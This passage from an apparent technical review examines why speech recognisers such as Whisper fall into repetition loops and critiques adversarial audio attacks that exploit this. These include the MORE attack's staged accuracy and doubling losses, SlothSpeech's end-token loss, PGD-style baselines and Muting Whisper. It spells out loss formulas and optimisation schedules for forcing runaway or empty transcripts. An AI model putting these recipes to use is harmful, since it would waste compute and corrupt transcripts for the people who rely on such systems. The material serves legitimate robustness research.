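After one copy of the phrase, the probability of starting it again is only 0.05 higher than that of the end token, so a tiny change in the audio could decide whether the transcript ends. After five copies, the gap is 0.92. If the gap stays that large, greedy decoding repeats the phrase until it reaches the token cap. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would eventually break the loop, but only after another 19 copies on average, assuming the decoder never leaves the phrase halfway through.

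Xu and colleagues did not measure the end token's probability. Probabilities add up to one, so when the repeated word becomes more likely, the other tokens' combined probability must fall, but the end token's could stay the same. Their model also lacked the audio input that might pull a speech recogniser's decoder out of a loop.

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, found that repetition reinforces itself in two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the model's context. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. In one of the models, the word that came to dominate a loop had usually become more frequent before the loop began. These models hold conversations, and nobody appears to have repeated the test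 on a transcription model.

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something has to produce the first repeat. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest one cause, based on models that reason in text. Suppose the training data continue with something new in a share 1 − p of cases and with a repeat in a share p. If the model can't tell which of n new continuations is correct, its best strategy in training is to give each of them a probability of

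(1 − p) / n

while the repeat keeps p. With p = 0.3 and five candidates, each new continuation gets 0.14 and the repeat gets 0.30, so greedy decoding repeats itself even though the training data usually moved on. Unclear audio could have the same effect on a recogniser, because it leaves several candidates for the next word while the earlier text remains easy to copy.

The copying probably depends on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a Transformer layer that controls how much information each position takes from the others. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes loops as cases where these heads outweigh all the others. Other researchers attribute loops to repetition in the training text. The two accounts overlap, since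 repeated text in training affects whether induction heads form. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the dispute is unresolved partly because the experiments that could show cause and effect cover only a few models, which the researchers had to train themselves.

### One attention head in Whisper

Whisper's decoder has two kinds of attention. Self-attention uses the text written so far, and cross-attention uses the encoder's output. *NPUsper* (2026) shows that in normal transcription, cross-attention moves forward through the recording as the decoder writes each word. If cross-attention stops following the recording, the decoder has little useful input except the text it has already written.

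Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, looked for the parts of Whisper large-v3 that control loops. They collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to make it loop. They then interfered with the cross-attention, self-attention and feed-forward part (which processes each position separately) of each decoder layer. One method, called patching, replaces a part's activations a with activations recorded on a clean recording that causes no loop:

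a′ = (1 − α) · a + α · a(clean)

With α = 1, the clean activations replace the originals completely. The other method, ablation, sets the activations to zero. If the loop disappears, that part of the model contributed to it.

Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect. The researchers report that changing only head 13 in layer 18 suppressed repetition by 78.1%.

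That last figure can't be a share of the 102 recordings, because 79 recordings would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%. It may be a reduction in the amount of repeated text, or a share of a smaller set. The figures for whole layers do fit the full set, at 78 and 13 recordings. The paper doesn't say whether the result for head 13 came from patching or ablation. It also gives no error rates for the repaired transcripts, so some could be free of loops only because they stop mid-sentence.

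Glazer and colleagues call head 13 one of 640 attention heads in the model, but that number covers only the decoder's cross-attention heads. Self-attention in the encoder and decoder adds another 1,280. The researchers also appear to have picked the head using the same recordings they scored it on, so the effect on new recordings may be smaller. The finding can't carry over directly to Whisper-small or turbo because their decoders have no layer 18.

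In a looping transcript the researchers examined, cross-attention activity in layer 18 started high and then declined, while self-attention activity stayed high. They suggest that a loop begins when cross-attention stops tracking the audio, and that self-attention then keeps the loop going. This would fit the self-reinforcement found in text models. But if self-attention keeps loops going, changing it should have stopped some of them. It stopped none, possibly because the copying is spread over several layers and the researchers changed one layer at a time.

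Another of their experiments shows that changing the encoder's output can be enough to cause loops. They passed the output of an intermediate encoder layer straight to the decoder, skipping the later layers and leaving the decoder unchanged. Across 400 recordings in three languages, loops began to appear when they used layer 27 and were most consistent at layer 30. Around 60% of the recordings showed this pattern. When they used the last two layers, the transcripts were normal again. An audio perturbation also works by changing what the encoder passes to the decoder, though perhaps in a very different way.

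### How often loops arise without an attacker

Loops are uncommon on ordinary speech. *CAST* (2026) describes a television captioning system that uses Whisper and flags repeated phrases, generally those that occur at least six times in a row. The system flagged 55 of 9,001 segments (0.61%), or about one per hour of audio.

Loops become more common when part or all of a recording contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model produced words for 40.3% of them, and 9.1% of those transcripts contained loops, or 3.7% of all the recordings. They also added other sounds before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and they reported loops in about 17% of the resulting transcripts. Adding silence instead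 produced loops in about 6%.

Much of that increase may come from the length of the recordings. With one second of added sound, hardly any transcripts contained loops or other known hallucinations, but with 30 seconds, 44.5% did. The longer recordings don't fit into one of Whisper's 30-second windows, so the way the software moves between windows may also contribute.

Short recordings can cause loops too. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper-small on speech impaired by poor muscle control. The recordings averaged 2.4 seconds, but the token cap was 200, which left ample room for loops. The character error rate, which is like WER but counts characters, was 103.57%. It fell by 26 percentage points when the researchers blocked repeated phrases, switched to beam search and tied the cap to the recording's length.

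*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison between models. The researchers took about 26,470 English recordings and replaced 30% of each with zeros, spread over several stretches. They then counted the words each model inserted and sorted them into loops and other errors. All the models in this table use autoregressive decoders. The last column is calculated by multiplying the researchers' figures.

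| Model | Inserted words | Share in loops | Words in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% | about 44,500 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% | about 3,600 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 10,187 | 49–57% | 5,000–5,800 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 7,689 | 49–57% | 3,800–4,400 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4,552 | 30% | about 1,400 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% | about 40 |

For Wav2Vec2, a CTC model with no autoregressive decoder, loops made up less than 2% of the insertions. This supports the view that the decoder causes the loops.

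These figures count words, so we can't tell from them how many recordings caused a loop. Whisper's output was capped at 440 tokens, and a single looping transcript can contain more than 400 inserted words, so Whisper-small's 44,500 looped words could come from as few as about 100 recordings, or from thousands with shorter loops. The other models in the table had a cap of 256 tokens. That difference could make each Whisper loop up to 1.7 times as long, but it can't explain the roughly thousandfold gap between Whisper-small and Qwen3-ASR.

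The ranking also depends on the audio. On 511 unaltered recordings of Indian-accented English, large-v3 wrote 213 looped words and Whisper-small only 3. All 213 could have come from one transcript, so this is weak evidence that the larger model is more likely to loop on such speech.

Newer recognisers that process a long recording in one pass can lose far more text to a loop. *Murmur* (2026) reports that VibeVoice-ASR lost whole recordings this way in 2% to 19% of runs, depending on the dataset.

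### Audio compression and decoder depth

Ginjala and colleagues think the newer models differ because they compress the audio by different amounts. Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech all pass encoded audio to a general language model. Qwen3-ASR compresses the audio least and Granite-Speech compresses it most, using a component called a Q-former to summarise it in a small number of vectors. The share of insertions that occur in loops rises with compression, from 3% for Qwen3-ASR to 30% for Canary-Qwen and about half for Granite-Speech.

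If compression removes details of the sound, the decoder has to rely more on the text it has already produced, which would make loops more likely. The loops that Glazer and colleagues produced by skipping encoder layers are consistent with this. But the three model families also differ in their developers, encoders, language models and training data, and Ginjala and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data. Whisper-small is also a problem for this explanation, because its decoder receives 50 audio positions per second with no Q-former in between, yet it produced by far the most looped words. A direct test would train the same model several times, changing only the compression.

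The evidence on decoder depth comes mainly from Zolkepli, who built 1,440 clips in which a sound unit repeats a known number of times. The ratio of copies in the transcript to copies in the audio is 1 when the count is correct and more than 1 when the model loops. The 95th percentile of this ratio, which 5% of clips reach or exceed, was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo. At 18.3, a word spoken five times appears about 92 times in the transcript. On ordinary speech in 58 languages, turbo looped on 4.7% of clips, compared with 0.9% for large-v3. All these tests used greedy decoding, without the retries at higher randomness that OpenAI's software can make.

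Turbo may loop more than large-v3 because it has far fewer decoder layers. Pipis and colleagues found a similar pattern in text models given competition mathematics problems. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one from the same family with 32 billion looped in 37%. Small models trained to imitate a larger one also looped far more than the larger model did. In one case, the small model looped in 30% of its answers and the larger one in 4%.

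But OpenAI also trained turbo further after removing the layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Zolkepli's results suggest that further training matters. Two versions of Whisper that other developers had trained further on Malay speech had 95th percentiles of 55.0 and 73.3, much worse than turbo's. One of them has the full 32 decoder layers, so a Whisper model can loop badly even when no layers have been removed.

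Large-v3's ratio of 1.00 also doesn't mean that it counts repetitions correctly, because a model that leaves some out also stays at or below 1. In *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), large-v3 wrote only about a quarter of the repetitions when a clip contained four or eight copies, and returned no transcript for 16 or 32. Glazer and colleagues observed the opposite when "hey" spoken ten times produced hundreds of copies. Repetition in the audio can evidently make the same model write too few copies or too many.

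Most natural loops also depend on the model. Zolkepli tested turbo on real recordings that had made large-v3 loop, and turbo looped on only 17.2% of them, even though its encoder derives from large-v3's.

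## Training the perturbation towards repeated text: the MORE attack

SlothSpeech makes the end token less likely but gives the decoder no particular text to write instead. In January 2026, Gao and colleagues published MORE (multi-objective repetitive doubling encouragement), which trains the perturbation to make the decoder write its own transcript a second time. The attack has two objectives, making the transcript wrong and making it long. Gao and colleagues suggest that people could use it to protect private speech by altering a recording so that a recogniser can't turn it into readable text.

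### Two goals in a fixed order

The attacker wants to make two quantities as large as possible:

maximise ( WER(f(x + δ), Y), |f(x + δ)| ), with no sample of δ larger than ε

Here f(x + δ) is the transcript of the attacked recording, Y is the correct transcript, and the vertical bars stand for the number of tokens. The formula doesn't settle which of two perturbations is better if one gives a WER of 95% and 100 tokens and the other gives 60% and 300 tokens. Gao and colleagues settle it by ranking the goals:

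S = the perturbations within the bound that give the highest WER

δ* = the perturbation in S that gives the longest transcript

Taken literally, this ranking always puts a higher word error rate (WER) ahead of greater length, so a 30-token transcript with a WER of 100% would beat a 400-token one with 99%. The attack only approximates this. It spends 50 steps making the transcript wrong, then drops that loss and tries to make the transcript longer.

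Gao and colleagues reject the simpler design of adding the losses and minimising the sum, because the gradients differ. The accuracy loss has a term for every token in the correct transcript, and many wrong transcripts would satisfy it. The stopping gradient comes mainly from one token at one step and, they argue, is usually smaller. If the attacker added the two, one would often dominate and the optimisation would become unstable.

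This is a real risk because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient at each audio sample. If the gradient at one sample is +0.010 for the accuracy loss and −0.001 for the end-token loss, the sum is +0.009, so the step lowers the sample's value, just as it would without the end-token loss.

### Stage one: a wrong transcript

The first stage starts with no perturbation and lowers

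L(accuracy) = −CE(f(x + δ), Y)

CE is the cross-entropy. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss makes the correct tokens less probable, as in an ordinary attack that targets only accuracy. This stage requires the correct transcript, but if the model makes few mistakes, its own transcript of the clean recording would probably work almost as well.

Cross-entropy is an imperfect substitute for WER. For a three-token text with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, lowering the first probability to 0.0001 raises the cross-entropy from 0.34 to 3.4, although only one of the three tokens is sure to change. But a wrong word changes the context for every later word, so errors tend to spread. On LJ-Speech, a set of recordings of one person reading aloud, training the perturbation with this loss alone raised the WER of Whisper-tiny from 5% to 94%, but the average transcript grew only from 19 to 31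 tokens.

### Stage two: writing the text twice

The second stage runs in blocks of D steps. In each block, the attacker

1. transcribes the current version of the recording with greedy decoding;
2. removes the end token;
3. writes the remaining text twice in a row, which gives the target Ȳ;
4. takes D gradient steps that make the target more probable.

The next block starts with a new transcription. The loss for the target is

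L(doubling) = CE(f(x + δ), Ȳ)

There is no minus sign this time, because the attacker wants the target to become more probable.

If the decoder writes "the cat slept" and stops, the target is "the cat slept the cat slept". The probabilities below are invented, and the last column shows how much each token adds to the loss before averaging.

| Position | Target token | Probability | −log(probability) |
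|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | slept | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 4 | the | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 5 | cat | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6 | slept | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Position 4, where the second copy begins, accounts for 77% of the loss. If the end token has a probability of 0.95 there, "the" can't become likely unless the end token becomes less likely. The doubling loss therefore suppresses the end token without having a term for it, and also specifies which token should replace it.

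Positions 5 and 6 train the perturbation to keep the decoder going after it has passed the old ending. SlothSpeech doesn't do this because its loss covers only the steps of the current transcript. The example gives positions 5 and 6 fairly high probabilities because of the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. Gao and colleagues cite this effect as an inspiration for the doubling loss. Positions 1 to 3 keep the existing text in place.

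The second stage also includes an end-token loss adapted from SlothSpeech:

L(end) = P(end) − P(runner-up)

MORE applies this loss at only one position, but it is not entirely clear which. The main formula uses the last position of the output, while the appendix uses the last position of the doubled text. Read literally, the appendix's description refers to the position where the second copy's last token should appear, one step before the decoder would normally stop.

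The attacker adds the two losses without weights and lowers the sum at every step of the block.

Gao and colleagues lengthen the target gradually, rather than starting with several hundred tokens, because they expect a very long target to destabilise the optimisation. They report no run that starts with a long target, so the benefit of lengthening it gradually is untested.

### From 22 tokens to the cap

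An average LibriSpeech transcript has about 22 tokens. If every block succeeded completely, the attack would progress like this:

| Block | Steps | Tokens in the current transcript | Tokens in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 22 | 44 |
| 2 | 11–20 | 44 | 88 |
| 3 | 21–30 | 88 | 176 |
| 4 | 31–40 | 176 | 352 |
| 5 | 41–50 | 352 | 704 |

Control tokens take up four of the 448 positions in Whisper's decoder, so the fifth target doesn't fit in the remaining 444. Gao and colleagues include a maximum length in their analysis of how much computation the attack takes, but they don't give a number for it or explain how they shortened targets that were too long.

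The table assumes blocks of ten steps. Gao and colleagues report a setting I of 10, but their algorithm has no I. I is probably D, because the target in their worked example stays the same from step 0 to step 9.

The first stage usually lengthens the transcript a little, which can reduce the number of blocks needed by one. If the doubling started from 31 tokens, the targets would be 62, 124, 248 and 496, so the fourth would exceed the limit.

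Real runs don't have to follow this schedule, because each target depends on the decoder's current output. If the decoder still stops after 22 tokens at the end of the first block, the next target has 44 tokens again. The length can also jump. Gao and colleagues print five of MORE's transcripts. Most begin with garbled text and then repeat a short phrase, such as "Well, I'm glad" or "What else is this?", dozens of times, and none repeats its whole opening.

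The likely explanation is that the perturbation only has to get the decoder past the old ending, and the decoder then loops by itself. The next target then consists mostly of the repeated phrase, so the next block trains the perturbation to sustain the loop. A transcript could grow from 40 tokens to the cap within one block this way. Checking this would require the transcript length after each block, which the researchers don't report.

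All five transcripts break off mid-sentence, one after "Well" and another after "It's", which suggests that the software cut them off at the cap. Their reported lengths range from 303 to 387 tokens, which would fit a single cap of 444 if the researchers counted tokens after removing the punctuation. The phrase "and her voice," should take four tokens with its comma and three without, so 444 tokens of it would count as 333. The reported length is 334. "Well, I'm glad." should drop from six tokens to four, which would turn 444 into 296. The reported length is 303, for a transcript that starts with other text.

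If this is right, MORE makes Whisper produce more tokens than the published figures indicate. An average of around 300 would also mean that most recordings reached the cap, so a higher cap might have produced much longer transcripts.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each loss contributes, Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on LJ-Speech with different parts removed. They don't name the model, but the results for the full attack match those for Whisper-tiny. Every figure is an average over 500 recordings, with the perturbation 35 or 30 decibels below the speech.

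| Losses used | WER at 35 dB | Tokens at 35 dB | WER at 30 dB | Tokens at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean recording) | 5.34% | 19 | 5.34% | 19 |
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 31 | 96.56% | 32 |
| End token | 47.10% | 116 | 61.62% | 124 |
| Doubling | 6.97% | 270 | 7.96% | 307 |
| Doubling and end token | 27.58% | 293 | 34.33% | 297 |
| Accuracy and end token | 92.42% | 121 | 95.72% | 147 |
| Accuracy and doubling | 93.92% | 234 | 96.68% | 269 |
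| All three | 90.85% | 297 | 94.80% | 327 |

The doubling loss contributes most of the length. Removing it from the full attack cuts the average transcript at 35 decibels from 297 tokens to 121, while removing the end-token loss cuts it only to 234. The doubling loss alone produces an average of 270 tokens, nearly 15 times the length for clean audio.

The attack leaves the opening of the transcript almost intact. The WER, which here ignores the extra length, rises only from 5.34% to 6.97%. The reader would see a nearly correct sentence followed by about 250 extra tokens. An attacker can therefore greatly increase Whisper's computation while preserving the words the user needs, as long as something removes the extra text.

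This result also explains how the WER stays high in the full attack after the first stage ends. The target always begins with the decoder's current output, so the doubling loss preserves the opening even if the first stage has made it wrong. The printed transcripts fit this account. For one recording, the accuracy-only attack gave "There's quite a very few dobs on the street", and MORE's transcript starts with the same words except for "dubs" instead of "dobs".

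The end-token loss makes the transcript less accurate. Alone, it raises the WER to 47%, and adding it to the doubling loss raises the WER from 7% to 28%. At 35 decibels, it adds 63 tokens to the transcript when the attack includes the accuracy stage and 23 when it doesn't.

The accuracy stage does little to lengthen the transcripts. At 35 decibels, the attack produces 293 tokens without it and 297 with it. At 30 decibels, the stage adds 30 tokens to the full attack, but when the second stage uses only the doubling loss, including the accuracy stage shortens the transcripts by 36 to 38 tokens.

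Removing the doubling loss alone cuts the average length from 297 tokens to 121, and removing the accuracy loss as well cuts it by only five more, to 116. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracy goal as important for length too, citing the full drop from 297 to 116.

Differences that small could be due to chance, and the researchers report no measure of spread. If transcript lengths had a standard deviation of 130 tokens, an average over 500 recordings would have a standard error of about 6. Chance could then easily explain a gap of four or five tokens, but not the much larger gap between 121 and 297.

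The versions may also have run for different numbers of steps. When the researchers removed the accuracy stage, it is unclear whether they gave its 50 steps to the second stage or dropped them. The comparison covers only the smallest Whisper model. On Whisper-large, SlothSpeech produced an average of 35 tokens on the same recordings and the full attack produced 232, so the doubling loss may matter more for larger models.

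### Whether the goals need separate stages

Gao and colleagues never directly tested their reason for separating the goals. They report no gradient sizes, and none of their experiments adds the accuracy loss to the other two in the same step.

The researchers' second stage is the kind of sum they warn about, because the doubling loss has a term for every token in a long target, while the end-token loss concerns one position. They added the two without weights, but removing either one after the accuracy stage made the transcripts much shorter, so both must have had some effect. These losses are easier to combine with each other than with the accuracy loss, though, because both aim at a longer transcript.

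Part of the problem may come from how MORE expresses the end-token loss. The loss uses the end token's probability P. When the token's score changes slightly, the probability changes by

P · (1 − P)

times as much. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. The gradient is therefore weak when the decoder is almost certain to stop, which is when the attacker most needs it.

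For the accuracy loss, the corresponding factor is 1 − p, where p is the probability of a correct token. This factor approaches 1 as the token becomes less likely, so the loss's gradient stays large for words that are already wrong. If the two losses are simply added, the accuracy loss could well overwhelm the end-token loss, as Gao and colleagues expect. An attacker could also deal with this by using the end token's score, which doesn't have the P · (1 − P) factor.

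Cheng and colleagues did use scores in their attack on models that converse in speech, and they added four losses in every step. One lowers the end token's score, one raises the scores of the most likely tokens, one raises the expected length, and one keeps the encoded audio similar to the original. The attack still made the output reach the token cap for most recordings.

Cheng and colleagues also tested giving the end-token loss too much weight. The weight grows exponentially over the output, and they varied the growth rate. Raising the rate from 4 to 6 makes the weight at the last step about seven times as large. On one model, this reduced the share of recordings that reached the cap from 87% to 79%. They attribute the decline to unstable gradients and to the end-token loss weakening the other losses, which is the problem Gao and colleagues describe. But the decline is modest, and a suitable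 weight avoided it. None of the four losses is designed to produce a wrong answer, so this is only indirect evidence about combining length and accuracy objectives.

The closest test of that combination is *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which attacked text chatbots with a loss for accuracy and a loss for length at the same time. Li and colleagues calculated the weights for the two losses from the two gradients instead of choosing them by hand. The weights add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Zexin Li co-wrote both this paper and MORE.

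If the accuracy gradient has length 10 and the end-token gradient is perpendicular to it with length 1, the method weights them by 1/101 and 100/101 respectively. A small descent step along the combined gradient lowers both losses by the same amount. Li and colleagues used the combined gradient to decide which words in a sentence to replace, so nobody knows how well the method would work on audio, where each step changes every sample.

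For models that describe images, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, combined an end-token loss with a loss that encourages repetition. They don't use a target text. Having noticed that the model's internal activations became smaller and less varied as outputs grew more repetitive, they penalise the size of those activations for each output token. The weight of this loss at step t is

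λ(t) = (L(end) / L(repetition)) / (a · ln t + b)

with both losses taken from the previous step and a and b set by the attacker. The ratio brings the repetition loss to the same size as the end-token loss, and the denominator gradually reduces its share. With the usual output limits relaxed, Fu and colleagues got outputs of up to 367 times the normal number of tokens.

Training in separate stages is one of several ways to keep one loss from dominating, and it is unknown whether it works better on Whisper than a well-weighted sum of the losses. Separate stages suit the doubling loss because it preserves the wrong opening from the first stage without a further accuracy term.

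### Gaps in the published account

Gao and colleagues give the number of accuracy steps, 50, but not the total number of steps or the step size α, so anyone trying to reproduce MORE would have to guess both. The total determines how many blocks the second stage has, and therefore how many times the target can double. If the total were 100, the second stage would have exactly the five blocks in the table above.

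The limit on the perturbation, ε, is also ambiguous. In one formula, ε is each recording's loudest sample divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, but the description of the experiments gives fixed values of 0.002 and 0.0035. With a fixed limit, the perturbation can be louder relative to the speech in a quiet recording than in a loud one, so the signal-to-noise ratio may vary considerably around the averages of 35 and 30 decibels.

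At least one of the printed lengths must be wrong, because the researchers list a 55-word SlothSpeech transcript in the appendix as 32 tokens. If this is only a copying mistake, it doesn't affect the main averages.

Gao and colleagues ran no listening test of their own. They recommend three defences, which are detecting repetition, limiting the audio's frequency range and training recognisers on attacked recordings, but leave testing them for later. It is therefore unknown whether MORE would still produce long transcripts if the attacker had to avoid obvious repetition.

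The paper first appeared on 5 January 2026, and Gao and colleagues revised it on 14 January. They promised to release the code once a venue accepted the paper, but they do not appear to have released it or posted a later version. Haque and colleagues, by contrast, linked to a code repository for SlothSpeech in their paper.

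## How these attacks compare with attacks on accuracy alone

Accuracy-only attacks are designed to make the words wrong, without controlling the length of the transcript. Gao and colleagues compared four of them with SlothSpeech and MORE, using the same Whisper models, recordings and limits on the perturbation. MORE's transcripts were roughly 8 to 14 times as long as those from the accuracy-only attacks, and almost as inaccurate on most models.

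### Four ways to choose a step

All four methods lower the probability of the correct transcript and clip the perturbation to the same limit. They differ in how they use the gradient at each step:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) uses only the sign of the current gradient.
- MI-FGSM, from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), adds the gradients from earlier steps to the current one and uses the sign of the total.
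- VMI-FGSM, from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), also corrects the current gradient using gradients at nearby points.
- SAGO, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, introduced, sets the gradient to zero wherever a speech detector finds no speech.

Suppose the gradient at one sample was −3 and −2 in the last two steps and is +1 now. PGD uses only the +1, while MI-FGSM uses the total, −4, and moves the sample the other way, so one contrary step doesn't undo earlier progress. MI-FGSM also rescales the gradients, which this example omits. SAGO's detector only trimmed the beginning and end of each recording, so the attack could still alter pauses inside a sentence.

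PGD is the most relevant of the four here, because the other three are designed to also work on models the attacker can't access. In the 2024 experiments, perturbations made on Whisper-tiny at 35 decibels gave Whisper-base a WER of 27% with PGD and 32% with MI-FGSM or VMI-FGSM. PGD produced the highest WER on Whisper-tiny itself, at 93%. PGD and SAGO remain common baselines, for example in *TransferBreaker* (2026).

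### Errors and length on the same recordings

These are the averages over 500 LibriSpeech recordings at 35 decibels, for the smallest and largest models:

| Attack | WER, tiny | Tokens, tiny | WER, large | Tokens, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 22 | 3% | 22 |
| PGD | 93% | 35 | 33% | 22 |
| MI-FGSM | 93% | 34 | 34% | 21 |
| VMI-FGSM | 88% | 32 | 30% | 21 |
| SAGO | 93% | 32 | 30% | 21 |
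| SlothSpeech | 47% | 119 | 34% | 80 |
| MORE | 91% | 296 | 54% | 301 |

On the four smaller models, MORE damages accuracy almost as much as PGD does, while also producing long transcripts. Across two sets of recordings and two noise levels, PGD had the higher WER in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the gap was under 3 points in all except two, and the largest was 6 points.

The two goals may conflict so little because they mostly affect different parts of the transcript. The wrong words take up the first 20 or 30 tokens, and the loop takes up the rest. Some conflict is still possible, because one perturbation of limited size has to achieve both goals.

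A louder perturbation reliably adds errors but doesn't always lengthen the transcript. Going from 35 to 30 decibels raised MORE's WER for all ten combinations of model and dataset, but it lengthened the transcripts for only six. On Whisper-large with LibriSpeech, the WER rose from 54% to 61% while the average length fell from 301 tokens to 278. Gao and colleagues say the louder setting generally gives significantly longer transcripts, but their figures don't support this. Once a loop starts, it may run to the token cap however loud the perturbation is.

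The averages also don't show how the lengths are distributed. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) placed a short sound before French recordings to make Whisper translate them into English instead of transcribing them. A weak version of the sound worked almost completely on about 43% of the recordings and hardly at all on the others. Attacks that cause loops may follow a similar pattern. SlothSpeech's average of 80 tokens on Whisper-large could mean that every transcript nearly quadrupled in length, or that one in five ran to about 320 tokens and the rest stayed normal.

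### Why wrong transcripts stay near their normal length

The accuracy loss has a term for each token of the correct transcript and none for anything after it, so making the transcript longer doesn't increase the loss. The loss may include the end token, but teacher forcing scores that token as if it followed the correct words, when the attacked decoder has usually produced different ones.

The decoder also seems to keep following the speech. In one printed example, Whisper transcribed "and it was a matter of course" as "If Anif wasn't battle with court" under PGD and as "If anything is in battle with court" under VMI-FGSM. The words are wrong, but some of the sounds and much of the rhythm survive. If cross-attention still moves through the recording at the usual pace, the end token should appear at about the usual time.

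Much of the growth in tokens on Whisper-tiny probably comes from invented words, which take several tokens each. The correct transcript of the sentence about Roman type has 11 words and 12 tokens. PGD's transcript has only one more word but six more tokens, and it includes invented words such as "ventenies" and "priorath". In the longer sentence above, PGD raised the number of words from 31 to 40 and the number of tokens from 32 to 60.

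### The odd result on Whisper-large

Whisper-large is the exception to the pattern. On this model, MORE produced more errors than any accuracy-only attack. At 35 decibels, it beat PGD by 20 points on LibriSpeech and 17 on LJ-Speech, and at 30 decibels, by 13 and 11 points. This is surprising because MORE stops using its accuracy loss after the first stage.

PGD appears to be the same as MORE's first stage. When Gao and colleagues removed the second stage from MORE on Whisper-tiny, the results were identical to PGD's. If the same holds for Whisper-large, the second stage must have raised the WER from 33% to 54%, even though the doubling loss tends to preserve what the decoder has already written.

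The end-token loss could explain why MORE caused a higher WER than PGD on Whisper-large. SlothSpeech caused as many errors as PGD on that model, so the two losses together might cause more than either does alone. Or the loops might start before the sentence ends and replace words that Whisper-large would otherwise have transcribed correctly. But either effect should also have raised the WER on Whisper-medium. PGD reached only 65% there, which left plenty of room for an increase, and MORE reached 64%.

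The PGD baseline may also have been weak. Olivier and Raj ran PGD for 200 steps, probably four times as many as in the MORE study. They reached a WER of 39% on Whisper-large with a peak limit of 0.0015, compared with 33% in the MORE study at the looser limit of 0.002. The comparison is rough because Olivier and Raj used only 75 recordings, decoded with beam search and did not cap the WER.

PGD results can also vary a lot within the same group's work. On Whisper-base with LibriSpeech at 35 decibels, PGD reached 72% in the 2024 paper and 89% in the MORE study. Both used 500 recordings from the same test set, the same limit and apparently the same number of steps. If unreported details can change the result by 17 points, they could account for much of MORE's 20-point lead on Whisper-large.

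Running PGD for as many steps as MORE's two stages combined would show how much of MORE's lead over PGD comes from the extra steps. Without that test, there is little reason to think that optimising for longer transcripts makes an attack better at causing errors.

### One transcript, three scores

Gao and colleagues cut long transcripts to the correct length before scoring them, so their WER figures exclude the repeated text. They did this to measure accuracy in the part where Whisper should be transcribing the speech.

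In the 31-word sentence about medieval craftsmen, for example, Whisper made four errors under SlothSpeech. It left out "that" and wrote "forms" for "form", "rollers" for "always" and "are" for "were". It then added about 62 words, starting with "But everything" and then repeating "Yeah, you're not" about 20 times.

| Scoring method | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 66 | 213% |
| Whole transcript, capped at 100% | 66 | 100% |
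| Cut to 31 words, then capped | 5 | 16% |

Cutting the transcript to 31 words leaves the 4 errors and the inserted word "But". Five errors in 31 words is 16.13%, the figure Gao and colleagues report.

From the score of 16%, a reader can correctly tell that the sentence is readable, but not that the transcript contains a loop. With the score of 213%, it's obvious that something is wrong, but not that nearly all of the sentence is right. The capped score of 100% is the least informative, because an empty transcript and one with every word wrong get the same score. The cap can also hide extra words in attacks on accuracy alone. Olivier and Raj's uncapped scores above 100% show that PGD made some transcripts longer than the correct text.

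At least one published score does not fit the stated method. SlothSpeech's transcript of the sentence about Roman type starts with the phrase "The Roman type of all these" written twice. Cut to 11 words, the transcript has 5 errors, or 45%, but Gao and colleagues list 73%. Either the printed transcript or the score must be wrong.

### Making the end token come early

An attacker can also aim for the shortest possible transcript. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output the end token first, leaving the transcript empty. The attacker places the sound before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged. The same sound works on recordings it wasn't trained on, whereas MORE and SlothSpeech optimise a new perturbation for each recording.

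The training looks for the sound a that maximises

P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x₁) · P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x₂) · … · P(y₁ = end | a ⊕ x_J)

Here a ⊕ x is the sound a followed by recording x, and the product runs over all J training recordings. The samples of a can reach 0.02, ten times the limit in MORE's quieter setting. Raina and colleagues think the sound probably resembles static.

In tests on LibriSpeech, attack sounds trained separately for each of eight Whisper models left between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts empty and reduced the average length from about 18 words to less than one. The encoder still has to process the audio, but the decoder stops almost immediately, so the attack reduces the computation per recording.

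Muting is probably easier than lengthening because the attack only has to make the model output the end token at the first step. To lengthen a transcript, the attack has to prevent that token at every step until the length cap, although a repetition loop makes this easier at later steps.

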